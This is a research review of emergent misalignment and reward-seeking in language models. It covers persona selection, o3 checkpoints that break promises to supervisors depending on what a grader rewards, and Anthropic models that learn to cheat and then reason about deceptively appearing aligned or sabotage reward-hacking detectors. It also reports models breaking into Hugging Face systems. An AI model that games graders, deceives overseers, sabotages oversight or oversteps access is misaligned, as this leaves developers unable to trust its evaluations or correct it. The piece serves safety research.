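Identical post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. In the December 2025 results, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 46% of the time after SFT and preference training, with no system prompt. The rate was 60% for the model previously trained on text about misbehaving AI and 35% for the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI. An instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the 35% rate to 24%.

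An early draft also reported that harmless further fine-tuning made some models return to the behaviour they had learned before post-training. The researchers dropped that claim after a longer test did not support it. Their post-training included no RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long RL run would erase the remaining differences. The questions also measured which action a model chose in a written answer, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

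### Strengthening a character or learning one

There is a similar dispute to the one over sharpening about behaviour. Narrow training might strengthen a character the model already represents, or teach a new disposition that happens to apply widely. Repeated sampling does little to show which has happened, so the evidence has to come from the model's internal activity, the amount of training required, or changes to the pretraining data.

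Marks, Lindsey and Olah state the first view most generally in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise it, a pretrained model can simulate many different characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a narrow task can then affect behaviour everywhere if it changes that character's traits.

Emergent misalignment takes little training to produce, which supports this view. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced it by adding a single direction to one of a model's many weight matrices. A change that small has little room for detailed instructions for misbehaving in dozens of situations, but it could easily amplify something already in the model. The effect is also easy to reverse, which supports the same view, although the conditional results suggest that some reversals are incomplete.

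Different kinds of harmful training also move models in a similar direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* paired each misaligned answer from its medical model with an aligned answer. Fine-tuning on harmful finance or sports data made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one in nine of ten validation pairs, just as fine-tuning on harmful medical data did. Such close agreement would be surprising if each training set had taught an unrelated disposition.

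The features that Wang and colleagues found are weaker evidence on this point than they appear. The researchers trained their autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text, so it could describe later changes only in terms of features useful for that text and might have missed a feature that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder trained on both the original and fine-tuned models would be better at finding new features.

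Two later papers partly avoid this problem by starting with the model before harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed, then tested whether they were enough to produce the behaviour, using random directions as a control. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is hard to explain if the fine-tuning created the disposition from nothing.

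The model must also learn something during fine-tuning. In the conditional experiments, a model learned to behave badly only when a prompt mentioned coding. The bad character may have come from pretraining, but the connection between that character and coding prompts came from the fine-tuning data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. It suggests testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in the role of other characters. If the Assistant still becomes malicious while the other characters remain intact, a simple shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the effect.

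The case for selection is weaker for beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for persona features inside their models. With refusals excluded, the gains were about three times as large on the trained traits as on the other tests, which suggests that much of what the model learned was fairly specific. They also compared 13 OpenAI models across 33 alignment evaluations and found only a weak average correlation between scores, 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. The largest common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation. Both figures are higher than expected by chance, so some general tendency probably exists, but most of the variation between these models did not come from a single good or bad character.

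*Alignment Pretraining* provides causal evidence that pretraining text affects later behaviour, but it did not test emergent misalignment. To test the selection account directly, researchers could combine the two experiments by pretraining one model on ordinary text and another on text with most of the villains and malicious assistants removed, then fine-tuning both on the same insecure code. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens characters learned in pretraining, the second model should learn to write insecure code equally well but give far fewer malicious answers to other questions.

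## Training against a grader and what the model comes to aim at

OpenAI's beneficial-trait training rewarded models for honest answers. A model can earn that reward because it aims to be honest, or because it has worked out that the grader rewards honesty. These two motives lead to different behavior only when the grader rewards something else or is absent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that an OpenAI model increasingly favored what the grader rewards as its RL training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in an open model and did not find it. Mathematical models give some reason to expect the effect mainly after large and varied RL runs, but their assumptions are hard to check in such runs.

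### Two aims that earn the same reward

A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a set of unit tests in training or a monitor in everyday use. A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions based on what it believes its grader will reward, even when that goes against the wishes of users or developers. A model can score highly without being reward-seeking, because it can learn which actions score well without any concept of a grader.

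Suppose the tests for a coding task check exactly what the user asked for. A model that aims to help the user and a model that aims to pass the tests will write the same program and get the same reward. Reward can favour one aim over the other only on tasks where the two aims lead to different actions, and a developer who finds such a task will usually treat it as a fault in the grader and fix it.

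Something other than reward must then decide which aim the model ends up with. The research group Geodesic shows in a toy model that it can be the starting mixture. The model chooses among several ways of thinking, and each update changes the score of option i, before the softmax, in proportion to

p_i × (r_i − average reward)

where p_i is the option's probability and r_i its reward. Two aims that both solve the task have the same second factor, so the more common one gets the larger update.

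Suppose a model starts out helping the user in 10% of its attempts and pleasing the grader in 20%. Both approaches always succeed, and the remaining attempts fail. Following the rule in very small steps gives:

| Success rate | Helping the user | Pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 15% | 75% |
| 99% | 6.5% | 92.5% |

The second aim was twice as common as the first at the start and 14 times as common at the end. If the starting shares were swapped, helping the user would finish at 92.5%, but the success rate would follow exactly the same path, so nobody could tell the two runs apart from their training curves.

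Real training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, so chance also affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally common options often ended with very different mixtures, depending on which option the model sampled early. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove language models behave this way. It cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar dynamics in language models, but they had first fine-tuned the models to contain a known mixture of behaviours.

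Where honest work and cheating would otherwise earn the same reward, a faulty grader gives cheating the higher reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns the honest approach but switches to cheating with enough further training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

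The obvious way to separate the two aims is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. This sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code the user would prefer. It may have done this to serve the user, or to satisfy the evaluator it imagined was running the test.

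Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as though an invented fact were true. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer. The researchers avoided showing AI systems acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply have copied the behaviour.

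The first tests used three choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership preferred, and what a fictional EU law required. The researchers expected the law to matter least and included it as a control.

Teaching one preference at a time gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. The same could happen with a grader, since a model that aims to help users may assume that graders reward what users want.

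So each copy of the model learned two opposing preferences. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and the leadership prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leadership, and zero for one that ignores both.

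Each preference used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, so each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens. The four parties form six pairs. With three style choices and two directions for each pair, the full set of comparisons needs 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In their main test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, even though it needs that tool to complete its programming task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task completed at all costs. The checkpoints came from a single o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

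| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader, whether that meant breaking a promise or keeping one that, according to the documents, the leadership wanted it to break. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

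Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the 87% rate afterwards does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, which the researchers suspect was because the documents discussed honesty so much. Comparing the two copies removes that shared effect, provided that both sets made honesty equally prominent.

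*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The difference is far too big to be sampling error, but both tests used the same training run, so they can't show how often other runs would produce it.

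### The trend over the training run

The style tests covered several checkpoints and 14 programming evaluations. On average, as training went on, the model sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Its preferences among those other three changed less. If RL had simply made the model more responsive to anything in the documents, those preferences should have strengthened too.

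The change was much less visible in the model's written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Those figures alone would suggest that the checkpoints were nearly the same.

To check the method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, but results on other tasks were less clear. A commenter on a forum post of the same title points out that on three of four evaluations, the version trained to please users showed no clear preference for them over the grader, or leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original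 model already favouring the grader and to the training to please users being weak. The method might also be biased towards the grader in general, but a constant bias would not produce a rising trend.

Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to *reward-hack*, or get a high score by unintended means. On one style choice, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, and Redwood had independently judged that it had learned the habit less fully. Since the ordinary gpt-oss-120b is a finished, publicly released model, its 33-point gap shows that leaning towards the grader is not confined to checkpoints without safety training.

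Reward-hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a simple game-playing agent that spins its boat in circles to collect points. The agent hacks its reward but has no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might see a way to cheat, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and do the task properly. That model seeks reward but behaves as its developers intended, at least while it expects to be graded.

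### The attempt with Olmo 3

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on o3 because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. In December 2026, during a course in AI safety research, vigji tried it on Ai2's *Olmo 3*, a family of open models released in late 2025 with its training data and checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji did not see the effect that Højmark and colleagues had found.

The amount and variety of RL may explain the difference. OpenAI's run was probably much larger than Olmo's and covered more kinds of task, although the company has not published the details. The starting points may also matter. Olmo models go through SFT and preference training before RLVR, and either stage could strengthen the aim of helping the user. By Geodesic's argument, a model with that starting mixture might keep the same aim throughout RL.

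The documents may also have worked less well on Olmo. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that a model could state its new belief when asked directly but often didn't use it while doing a task. They changed the fine-tuning recipe to make the belief more prominent, but the models still seldom recalled it on some tasks. A reward-seeking model that doesn't think of the invented preference will show no gap. Repeating the test with the same documents on an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader would show whether the method can detect this tendency in Olmo models.

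RLVR appears to make Olmo more alert to evaluation. At 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3.1 Think differs from Olmo 3 Think only in having about three more weeks of RLVR. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, by researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, found that the newer model mentioned being evaluated about twice as often. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because noticing a test is different from acting to please whoever grades it. But it is a reason to repeat vigji's experiment on Olmo 3.1 Think.

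### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If the amount and variety of RL matter, researchers need a way to predict their effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread with measurable quantities. The paper tests it on several RL pipelines and on models of different sizes.

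The most basic pressure of this kind follows from the update rule above. If a trait appears in a share p of answers, training pushes its log-odds up in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose answers with the trait score 0.7 on average and the others score 0.5. If the trait appears in 20% of answers, the push is 0.16 × 0.2, or 0.032. At 1%, the push is about 0.002, roughly one-sixteenth as strong. So a rare trait spreads slowly at first, even when it is useful. As in the grammar experiment, training strengthens whatever is more common in successful answers, whether or not it helped produce them.

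The variety of training environments could matter because practice in one can carry over to others. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 updates divided equally among the environments, a trick that works in only one environment improves only from the updates there, while a general strategy also improves from each update elsewhere, by half as much.

| Environments | Practice for each local trick | Practice for the general strategy in each environment |
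|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

With 100 environments, the general strategy gets about 50 times as much effective practice as any local trick, even though total training is the same.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, applies this idea to reward-seeking and leads to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In each environment, the model being trained either reasons about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own success rate. Either rate can eventually reach 100%, and it rises faster the more often the model uses that approach. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts with a higher success rate and the ordinary approach doesn't catch up quickly. It can also become dominant from an equal start if it improves much faster.

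When training uses many environments, gains in one spread to similar ones. In the simulations, a tendency to seek reward came to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, as long as there were enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. Either assumption could be false. A commenter suggests that task-specific aims might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Another points out that reasoning about the grader is extra work, which matters most when the model must first become good at the task anyway. The toy model also assumes that ordinary skill at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which its author considers probably unrealistic.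 Without that assumption, reward-seeking could be more likely, since a reward-seeker could then use every ordinary skill the model learned.

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument explains why training should favor a general strategy over many local tricks, but not which general strategy it will favor. Doing what the user asked and reasoning soundly also apply in every environment. When following the user and following the grader earn the same reward, a variety of environments alone doesn't favor following the grader. Reward-seeking has the advantage when graders are often slightly wrong, or when guessing what a grader checks is easier than guessing what a user wants. The o3 results fit the hypothesis, but a single run can't test it. Testing it would take several runs with equal compute and different numbers of environments, each followed by the same measurement of the gap.

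### When the grader rewards cheating

In the experiments described so far, the researchers invented the conflict between the grader and other people. In real training, a conflict arises whenever a model can pass the tests without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, then trained it by RL on programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and knew were vulnerable to cheating.

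The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, 50% of its answers included reasoning about deceptively appearing aligned. When they asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that here the model found and practised the bad behaviour through its own attempts.

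After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Similarly, the models trained on mixed data misbehaved only when a prompt resembled the insecure-code examples.

A technique called inoculation prompting worked much better. During RL, the researchers added a line to the system prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The actions and rewards were nearly the same as before, so the spread from cheating to broader misalignment must have depended heavily on what the cheating meant in context. A model that cheats with permission isn't defying anyone, so training is less likely to strengthen a deceptive or hostile character. The control in which users asked for insecure code for a security class worked in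 a similar way.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* offers a more general version of this explanation, in which RL can strengthen only the motivations active when the model tries something out, so changing those motivations may change what the model learns from the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured behaviour, not this proposed mechanism, and their result could also fit an account in which the prompt confines the bad behaviour to conversations that permit it. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable generalisation.

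The effect of learning to cheat also appears outside Anthropic's models and environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Telling the model about the cheats in the prompt produced more of the extreme examples of misalignment, while some runs that used synthetic documents had a higher overall rate. However, vigji found no sign that ordinary RLVR had made Olmo 3 seek reward.

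### What good behaviour under a grader can tell developers

If a model behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty, a high score on an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model may also be hard to correct, because training it against bad behaviour might only teach it what graders reward in that situation. As preliminary support, they cite work by Schoen and colleagues, whose alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Whether such models are hard to correct is still an open question, and Højmark and colleagues put it first in their list, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. They think the case for expecting difficulty is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later.

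The belief test can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to another goal, because both would follow the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common first reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training was that the model only wanted reward on the task at hand and was therefore less worrying. Meinke, who co-authored the belief test, doesn't think this makes reward-seeking safe. In a recent incident, models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He attributes this to the pursuit of a high score, since their training had surely never rewarded that particular act, though the incident alone can't rule out other motives.

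The test may also stop working on more capable models. One of the test's developers, commenting under the forum post, expects such models to be better at noticing that a belief they learned from synthetic documents is false. A model that noticed this would show no gap, whatever its aims.

Researchers can also look inside the network for signals that the model is aware of a grader. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a commenter quotes in the same discussion, reports that these signals were stronger in the relevant training environments than in everyday use. Weakening them lowered the model's reward and made it drop some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies, which should have appeared if the model had behaved well only to avoid a bad grade.
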